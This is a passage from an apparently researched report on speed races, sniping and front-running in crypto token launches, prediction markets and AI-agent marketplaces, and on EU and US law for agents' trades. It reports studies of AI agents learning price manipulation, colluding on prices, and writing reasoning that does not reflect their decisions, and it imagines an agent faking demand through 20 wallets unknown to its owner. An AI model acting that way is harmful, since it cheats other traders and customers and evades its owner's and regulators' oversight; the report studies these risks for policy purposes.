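Sellers also have to be fast enough to use the delay. EconoTimes' *Polymarket's Nex Logs 3.76-Millisecond P99 Order Latency in Tests* (2026) describes a new trading engine that Polymarket may launch in mid-December. In tests, the engine handled 99% of cancellations within 3.2 milliseconds, compared with about 628 milliseconds for the existing system. Some cancellations on the existing system evidently take longer than the 150-millisecond delay, so a faster engine could make the delay much more effective.

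Settling a market on an average price makes it less valuable to predict or move the price at any one instant. But it doesn't protect traders whose offers are outdated, and a fast trader can calculate much of the average before the market closes.

These measures haven't driven bots away. In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, Armani (2026) classified the accounts that accepted offers between 15 February and 15 March, more than a month after the first fee. Bots made up 62% of volume in 15-minute markets, 55% in 5-minute markets, 45% in hourly markets and 31% in those lasting four hours or more. In the 5-minute markets, 6,189 bot accounts made 56 million trades, or about 9,000 each, while 43,898 casual accounts averaged fewer than four trades.

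The fee may still have partly worked, because Armani has no comparable figures from before January, and many of these bots may do something other than exploit outdated prices. The figures also don't distinguish AI agents from ordinary programs.

Polymarket now also earns money from fast trading. Chepkova describes the fees as going to traders who post offers, but Armani reports that Polymarket collected $23.7 million in 83 days and passed on only 20% to 25% of it. Like a launchpad that taxes snipers, Polymarket would lose income if it drove all the fast traders away.

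Crypto.com's rule is more openly unequal. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025) reports that the company delays customers' sports bets by three seconds but exempts market makers, the traders who regularly post offers. A delay that limits the advantage of speed for most traders can therefore still favor professionals.

### Where the likeness to a token launch fails

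| Market | Does being first pay? | Is the price stuck until someone trades? | Are slower parties stuck with the loss? | Main difference from a token launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token launches | Yes, if others buy later | Yes, unless a tax or auction changes it | Largely, once they decide to buy | |
| Stock exchanges | Yes, when an offer is outdated | Yes, very briefly | Partly, since firms can widen their prices | The loser posted the offer and is often a professional |
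| Marketplaces of AI agents | Only if buying agents favour early offers | No, sellers can quote new prices | No, the buying agent can wait | The cause is how agents choose, not a queue |
| Prediction markets | Yes, when the odds lag behind events | Yes, briefly | Partly, since sellers can widen prices or use a delay to withdraw | The contract soon pays a definite sum |
| Concert tickets | Yes, under first come, first served | Yes, because the seller keeps it low | Largely, since another concert is a poor substitute | Tickets run out and somebody uses them |

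Ticket sales are the most similar to token launches, but ordinary bots already exploit them, so AI agents may not add much. Marketplaces of AI agents are the least similar, and they are the only market discussed here in which the AI itself creates the advantage of speed. Anyone able to change the agents may therefore be able to reduce that advantage.

### Whether agents find the advantage by themselves

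The shopping agents didn't set out to exploit speed, so their behavior doesn't show that agents will discover a speed advantage and pursue it without instructions.

The nearest evidence concerns manipulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) trained a trading agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. In its simulated market, one large trade moved the price less than several small trades of the same total size. That can let a trader profit from a round trip, buying an asset and selling it back, without knowing anything about the asset. The agent was given no description of how trades affected the price, but it learned to make profitable round trips. A reward that counts only profit does not discourage such an agent from profiting through manipulation.

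Language-model traders also use some tactics for getting ahead of competing orders. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, agents beat the best standing offer by the smallest possible amount, which put them in front while giving up almost no profit. The Ethereum bots that raised their bids in the smallest permitted steps used a similar tactic.

Neither study shows an agent learning that it should respond sooner. An agent would have to notice that it lost a trade by being late, which can't happen in a simulation where everyone trades in rounds. The agents that built trading bots in EVAGE don't settle whether agents learn this either, because they started from published strategies and worked towards a profit.

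The gap may not matter much in practice. If speed is profitable, an owner can tell an agent to be fast, as the owners of ordinary bots have always done. An agent discovering the advantage of speed without being told matters most when its owner has a different goal. A restaurant owner might ask an agent to increase sales and never learn that it had started sending hasty proposals to be first.

### Colluding instead of racing

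Agents that learn what a market rewards may also learn not to compete. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which pricing agents using GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. Small changes in the wording of their prompts raised or lowered prices. In another experiment, firms run by language models divided markets between themselves.

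*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested which conditions encourage collusion. Language models played both buyers and sellers, traded at most one unit each per round, and could store memories between rounds. Collusion was far more common when the sellers had a way to talk to one another. It weakened under oversight by a regulator, but began earlier and grew stronger when the sellers were under pressure to raise their profits.

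If trading agents colluded, they would save the resources they waste on racing, but late buyers at a token launch would lose just as much. In a marketplace for ordinary goods, collusion could be worse for customers than racing, because sellers who race to answer may still undercut each other. Competition can also weaken without AI, as it did when bidding for Arbitrum's express lane collapsed.

Collusion may also be hard to detect from what agents write. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a study in which the most collusive model wrote openly that it intended to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not reliably reflect how it made decisions. The model with the most reliable written reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. Most of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and according to the survey, few studies have observed agents trading together in live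 ones.

### Whether more agents mean more harm

In Capponi and Zhu's lottery model, a few competing bots are enough to cause most of the harm. If the number of bots rises from ten to a hundred, the bots spend only a little more on the race and late buyers lose no more than before.

More agents do more damage if they reach new victims. They also do more damage if they buy together in predictable ways, as the agents in DX Terminal Pro did, because snipers can then make larger profits with less risk.

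Fast traders can also make a crash worse by withdrawing together. Aldridge cites research on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. High-frequency traders amplified the crash as offers to trade disappeared, but they didn't trigger it.

In an ordinary market, however, more competition should help customers because sellers have to offer better terms, provided that buyers compare offers. If shopping agents take the first acceptable offer, adding more sellers may only make that offer arrive sooner.

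### Market rules as a layer of alignment

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, tries to change the systems themselves. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that a market's rules matter too. If the rules reward racing, delaying or manipulating, agents may learn to do these things even if no single agent is faulty. On a stock exchange, an honest agent that posts offers and refuses to race will keep losing its owner's money.

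Under one proposal, designers would write an explicit mathematical model of how a market receives, ranks and matches orders. In the proposal's own model, a buy order and a compatible sell order react to produce a trade, and a better-priced order blocks a worse one from matching. A designer could then try to prove that the market never comes to rest while a buyer is bidding more than a seller is asking.

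Such a proof wouldn't rule out sniping, which depends on how traders respond to the rules. Inverso and colleagues make this distinction. Their position paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that formal models would lead to better markets.

Older evidence supports the general idea. Aldridge describes a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which simulated traders bid at random but couldn't trade at a loss. Their market was nearly as efficient as one with human traders. Without that restriction, random traders did much worse. Rules also have a practical advantage over training, because they apply to every agent in the market, including those from careless developers.

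But market rules can't fully remove the advantage of speed. In Magentic Marketplace, the bias towards early offers came from the buying agents. A rule that delivered offers together might help, but not if the model always picks the first item on a list.

A more serious objection is that agents, or their owners, can move to a market with weaker rules. Trading can shift quickly. When Polymarket introduced 5-minute crypto contracts in February 2026, weekly volume in the 15-minute contracts fell from $260 million to $143 million within a week, according to Armani. Those traders moved for a faster product rather than to escape a rule, but they had little reason to stay. Exchanges seem aware of the risk. The crypto exchange Kraken delays orders that accept existing offers on some of its futures, but exempts its ten most liquid markets to avoid slowing active traders there.

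The objection is weaker where the potential victims can also move to another market. Snipers on a stock exchange or prediction market need other traders to post offers, and those traders may prefer a market that protects them. If they left, the snipers would have nothing to snipe. At a token launch, the creator chooses the platform, and late buyers have to go where the token is sold. A launchpad with good protection could therefore lose business to one with weaker protection, even if every late buyer preferred the protection.

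## What the law forbids and who answers for an agent's trades

Legislators could keep launchpads from competing through weak protection by setting the same rules for all of them. But neither the EU nor the US has a general rule against buying a new token quickly. Their existing laws target traders who use confidential information or who deceive or manipulate others.

People who object to sniping often mix these two wrongs with a third complaint, that the sniper was merely faster.

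| Trader | Used confidential knowledge? | Deceived or manipulated anyone? | Merely faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sniper | No, if it reacts to public data | Usually not | Yes |
| Creator who secretly funds early buyers | Yes | Yes, if the wallets pass for strangers | No |
| Friend who learns the launch time from the creator | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Sandwich attacker reading a public mempool | No | Arguably | Partly |
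| Sandwich attacker with access to private orders | Yes | Arguably | No |

In the earlier example, late buyers lose 3 ETH whether the sniper is an outsider or the creator using a secret wallet. The size of their loss is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone broke the law.

### What the EU's rules cover

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) prohibits insider dealing and market manipulation. Article 86 limits both prohibitions to crypto-assets that have been admitted to trading or for which someone has requested admission. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes (2024), in *Crypto-Asset Market Abuse Under EU MiCA*, take this to mean admission to a trading platform regulated under MiCA. Most tokens launched on pump.fun or Uniswap never reach that stage, so these prohibitions probably don't cover most launch sniping.

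Once a token qualifies, the rules apply to trades in it anywhere, including on decentralised exchanges and outside the EU, although Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes argue that a case should have a genuine link to the EU. If a project requests a listing before its launch, the rules would cover its token from the first trade. They don't protect buyers of a memecoin made in a minute, who are much more likely to encounter snipers.

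MiCA defines inside information as precise, non-public information that would probably have a significant effect on a crypto-asset's price if it became public. Article 89 forbids trading on it. The ban covers people who have the information because of their position with the issuer, their job or their role in running the blockchain. It also covers anyone else who has it and "knows or ought to know" that it is inside information.

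A friend who learns the launch time from the creator could therefore be liable if MiCA covers the token. The definition fits a launch time awkwardly, because a token that hasn't launched has no price for the news to affect. It is a much better fit for a creator's secret plan to sell everything ten minutes after launch.

The creator could be liable too. The EU's older rules for shares exempt some people who trade on knowledge of their own plans, but Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes point out that MiCA has no such exemption.

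American insider-trading law is narrower, because it requires someone to have breached a duty or misappropriated the information. If a creator willingly tells a friend when a token will launch, the friend hasn't stolen anything, and the creator may owe no such duty to future buyers. Prosecutors had a clearer case against a former Coinbase employee, and they won it. He had learned through his job which tokens the exchange would list, and he took part in a scheme to buy them beforehand.

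The European Union's manipulation rule, *Article 91 Prohibition of market manipulation* (2023), covers trades likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and trades likely to secure an "abnormal or artificial" price. It exempts either kind if made for legitimate reasons.

A creator who splits a purchase among new wallets to make it look like interest from strangers gives a misleading signal about demand. An outside sniper raises the price by 44% in the example, but so would any buyer spending 2 ETH. A sandwich attack is harder to classify. The attacker's first purchase is real, but its only purpose is to make the victim pay more, so a regulator could argue that the resulting price is artificial.

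Article 91 also forbids securing a dominant position over a token's supply in a way that creates unfair trading conditions. The case against the sniper in the example would be weak on this ground. It briefly owns every token outside the pool, but anyone can still buy the other 833,333 from the pool.

### Trading ahead of orders that everyone can see

MiCA expressly treats a client's pending order as inside information for a company that executes orders for clients. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes consider it legally ambiguous whether other traders may trade ahead of an order in a public mempool, because anyone can see the order and blockchains like Ethereum have no natural sequence for executing transactions. They see a stronger case against a server operator who trades ahead of orders that only the operator and the sender can see.

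ESMA's *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025) argues that front-running can be harmful even when the mempool is public. Wallet providers and the operators of nodes and private relays may see an order before the public does, and whoever proposes a block briefly has a monopoly over its contents. Many users don't know that a public mempool exists. ESMA therefore recommends looking at who has an advantage in information or power, instead of treating all arbitrage as benign and all front-running as harmful.

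By that standard, a sniper on Base who sees a launch when everyone else does and pays the normal priority fee has only a small advantage of either kind. F2Pool, which filled its own blocks with its own purchases from the Status.im sale, had a large one. The standard seems sensible, but it sets no exact limit on how much advantage a trader may have.

ESMA's *Guidelines On supervisory practices for competent authorities* (2025) suggest that national regulators monitor for "abusive MEV strategies". They also list front-running by validators as an example of possible insider dealing. Regulators must make every effort to comply and must explain why if they don't. But the guidelines don't define "abusive", and ESMA acknowledged in a separate paper that MEV had no legal definition and that there had been very few enforcement cases.

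British regulators have been more tentative. According to ESMA, a 2024 research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported disagreement over whether MEV raises concerns about manipulation, and recommended studying the context and incentives before calling any type of MEV abusive. The UK's market-abuse rules for crypto-assets are due to take effect in October 2027.

### The brothers who tricked the trading bots

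The best-known American prosecution over MEV was against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting trading bots in April 2023.

ESMA likened the brothers' alleged scheme to "a sandwich attack on a sandwich attack". The bots involved were carrying out sandwich attacks. Each sent its purchase, the victim's order and its own sale as a single package. Software called MEV-Boost normally hides a block's contents from the validator until the validator has committed to proposing the block. Prosecutors alleged that the brothers ran validators, lured the bots with bait transactions and used a bug in MEV-Boost to see the packages early and take them apart. The bots' purchases then went through without the sales that were supposed to follow.

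Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud, launder money and receive stolen property. A jury deadlocked in November 2025, leading to a mistrial. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them both.

Clarke ruled that the government hadn't shown any material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or deceptive act important enough to support a fraud conviction. She said the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct" (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use. Crypto lawyers welcomed the decision as a defeat for the prosecution's "honest validator" theory, which they feared would let the government impose its own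 code of conduct on validators.

The ruling probably ends the case, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government can't appeal this kind of acquittal after a jury has deadlocked. But Clarke expressly left open whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke laws they hadn't been charged under, and other judges don't have to follow her reasoning. The case also couldn't settle whether sandwich attacks are legal, because nobody had charged the bots' operators.

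Clarke compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg. In 2022, Eisenberg drained funds from the lending platform Mango Markets by buying a token on the exchanges where the platform got its prices. Toon reports that charges over the exploit were overturned in 2025 on similar reasoning.

Both decisions suggest that prosecutors will struggle to convict an outside sniper of wire fraud, since the sniper makes no promise or statement to the late buyers. A creator who promises to hold tokens while secretly selling them faces a much higher risk of conviction.

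### Why memecoin buyers lost their securities claims

Some buyers have sued under American securities law, which requires sellers of securities to register them or qualify for an exemption. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said in February 2025 that typical memecoins aren't securities and that federal securities law therefore doesn't protect their buyers. A staff statement doesn't bind the courts, but two judges reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about the tokens in their cases.

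Both applied the *Howey* test, from a 1946 Supreme Court case. Under this test, a sale is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from somebody else's efforts.

In *Azad v. Jenner* (2026), the plaintiff Lee Greenfield, who said he had lost more than $40,000, claimed that tokens named after Caitlyn Jenner were unregistered securities. The Block's *Judge says Caitlyn Jenner's JENNER memecoin is not a security* (2026) reports that Judge Stanley Blumenfeld found no common enterprise and left the remaining state-law claims to the state courts. He therefore didn't decide whether Greenfield could recover his money under those claims.

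A lawsuit over pump.fun, filed in January 2025, deals more directly with sniping. The plaintiffs alleged that pump.fun, the Solana organisations and the software company Jito Labs together enabled early buyers, insiders and bots to manipulate the order of transactions at ordinary users' expense. This summary comes from *Crypto Developer Jito Labs Wins Dismissal of Class Action* (2025) by Skadden, the law firm that represented Jito. The plaintiffs voluntarily dropped Jito in September 2025, so the court never ruled on its role.

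According to DL News, Pump.fun argued that the plaintiffs hadn't identified any presales or insider allocations, and that its promises of fairness were at most "non-actionable puffery", meaning sales talk too vague to sue over.

On 31 August 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed all claims against Solana Labs, the Solana Foundation and five of their executives. Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit* explains that she also rejected the securities claims, which concerned the tokens FRED and GRIFFAIN. She held that pooling buyers' money in a bonding curve doesn't by itself create a common enterprise. She wrote that insiders buying early and selling before a crash is "the opposite of the shared fortunes a common venture requires". Pump.fun's fortunes weren't tied to the buyers' either, because it collected its 1% fee whether they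 made or lost money.

The plaintiffs' evidence that early buyers profited at their expense therefore weakened their securities claim.

McMahon also dismissed the claims for trading losses, because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately linked those losses to the defendants' conduct. Two plaintiffs can still pursue racketeering claims against Baton, the company behind pump.fun, and three of its founders. They allege fraud in the chief executive's public statements and the operation of an unregistered money-transmission business. They seek compensation for transaction fees and "execution losses", presumably the cost of having their orders filled at worse prices. The court hasn't yet decided whether these claims are true, and none of them is against the snipers.

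Trading a token can involve fraud even if the token isn't a security. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes describe a successful case by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission against an associate of the entrepreneur John McAfee, over schemes to promote tokens on Twitter and then sell them. But such a case depends on what someone told buyers, and an outside sniper may have told them nothing.

### A law against getting round limits

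In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or rules on the order of purchases. Despite the act's name, a violation doesn't depend on whether the buyer used a bot. Someone who buys six tickets in a tenth of a second doesn't break the law if the limit is six and she follows the queue rules.

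The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used the act in January 2021, against three groups of ticket brokers in New York. They agreed to judgments of more than $31 million, but had to pay only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. President Trump ordered stricter enforcement in March 2025. That August, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per customer. Each account could have stayed within that limit, much as a sniper with 34 wallets can stay within a token's cap for each wallet. The company had argued that the act didn't apply because it didn't use bots.

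This test has some clear advantages for AI agents. An agent can read a posted limit before it acts, and investigators can compare the limit with what the agent bought without working out what it intended. The act also covers people who resell illegally obtained tickets if they could control the conduct or should have known about it. An owner who says the agent bought the tickets on its own would still have had the ability to control it.

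The test would be harder to apply to token launches. If a token's program limits each wallet to 5,000 tokens, a buyer with many wallets can say she followed the rule exactly. The launchpad would have to state that the limit applies to each person and have a way to check who controls each wallet.

A BOTS Act for tokens would also protect buyers only if the seller posts a limit, and most creators on Four.meme seem to skip even the optional anti-sniper fee. The law would therefore help enforce limits on launchpads that set them, but it wouldn't protect buyers on the others.

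### An agent told only to make money

Suppose a user gives an AI agent 2 ETH and tells it to make money. The agent studies past launches, writes a sniping bot and takes 3 ETH from late buyers. If the bot uses only public information, the user has probably committed no offence, because a person could legally make the same trades. Researchers don't know how often agents would snipe unprompted.

Intent matters if the agent goes further. It might notice that tokens with many holders attract more buyers, then spread its purchases among 20 new wallets to make a token look popular.

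To convict the user of wire fraud, American prosecutors would have to prove that she intended to defraud someone. Carelessness wouldn't be enough. She didn't tell the agent to fake demand and may not know that it did. If she finds out and leaves it running, the case against her becomes much stronger. Deliberately refusing to look can also count as knowledge.

The developer is even further from the trade and may not know that the user is trading tokens. Ignorance would be a weaker defence if the developer's own tests had shown that the agent manipulates markets when told to maximise profit. A launchpad that only executes the agent's orders would be hard to convict too, unless it knew about the scheme and helped. The user, the developer and the launchpad could therefore all escape a fraud conviction, and prosecutors can't charge the agent because it isn't a legal person.

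EU law relies less on intent. Article 91 prohibits trades that are likely to give misleading signals, so the 20 wallets could amount to manipulation even if the user knew nothing about them. But the exception for legitimate reasons could make purpose relevant again, and it is unclear whether a court would consider the user's reasons or the agent's. The article also applies only to a "person", so a regulator would have to treat the agent's trades as the user's own. That seems reasonable when the agent is using her money and wallets.

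When a company commits insider dealing, Article 89 extends liability to the individuals "who participate in the decision" to trade. If the company's agent reads a leaked launch plan and buys the token by itself, there may be no such individual. A court might decide that the employee who set up the agent took part in the decision, but the wording doesn't make this certain.

### Whom to hold responsible

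One option is strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if they neither intended it nor were careless. Applying it to the user would remove the excuse that the agent acted alone and give her a reason to choose a careful agent.

Before making users liable for their agents' trades, legislators would have to decide which harms to cover. If a user had to compensate every late buyer who lost money, she would be liable for trades that anyone else could legally make by hand. If she had to pay only for manipulation, legislators would have to define manipulation in a way that doesn't require intent. She might also be hard to find, since anyone can create a wallet without giving a name.

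A developer is easier to find and can fix the same fault for thousands of users. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a late buyer. Extending it to such losses could make developers of general-purpose models responsible for trades they never see. It could also be unfair to a developer whose safeguards the user had removed.

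A duty to supervise would require owners or platforms to watch for bad behaviour and stop it. EU rules for trading in shares and other financial instruments already require firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and be able to cancel all their orders at once. MiCA's Article 92 requires anyone who professionally arranges or executes crypto trades to have systems for preventing and detecting abuse. Barczentewicz and de Gândara Gomes agree with ESMA that this includes professionals who trade with their own money. A company running a hundred trading agents might therefore already have to monitor them, but a hobbyist running one would not.

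ESMA describes a 2023 recommendation on decentralised platforms from the International Organization of Securities Commissions, the global body of market regulators. It asks regulators to consider whether whoever controls a service, or has enough influence over it, can identify, disclose and reduce the effects of MEV strategies. This could cover a launchpad whose founders can change its rules, but it would be harder to apply to a program that nobody can change.

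A supervisor can't approve each trade when trades take a fifth of a second, so she would have to inspect the bot's code and set limits before it runs. Reading the agent's explanations may not help much, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it made its decision. A supervision duty is therefore more useful for stopping repeated misconduct than for preventing the first bad trade.

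Regulators could also require agents to identify themselves. European stock exchanges must already be able to tell which orders come from algorithms, which algorithm produced each order and who was responsible. A similar system could link an AI agent's wallets to its owner, so investigators could find the person behind 20 apparently unrelated buyers.

On a public blockchain, however, the owners most worth finding would be the least likely to register their agents. Even an honest owner might not know whether to label an ordinary bot that an agent had written. A public label could also make an agent's trades easier to predict and exploit. Giving the owner's identity only to regulators or the platform would reduce this risk, but someone would have to keep those records secure.

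Rules built into the market work without anyone having to prove intent. A launch tax costs a sniper the same whether a person ordered the purchase or an agent chose it, and a batch auction gives neither a better price for arriving early. Such rules seem more suitable than fraud law for outside snipers, who usually deceive nobody.

But the people who set these limits often profit from weak ones, and traders can get round caps by using more wallets. A law could require launchpads to offer minimum protections and could punish traders who evade them, as the BOTS Act punishes evasion in ticket sales. Such a law would be easier to enforce against a company with offices and known founders than against an anonymous program on a blockchain, so some launches would probably move to places where enforcement is harder.
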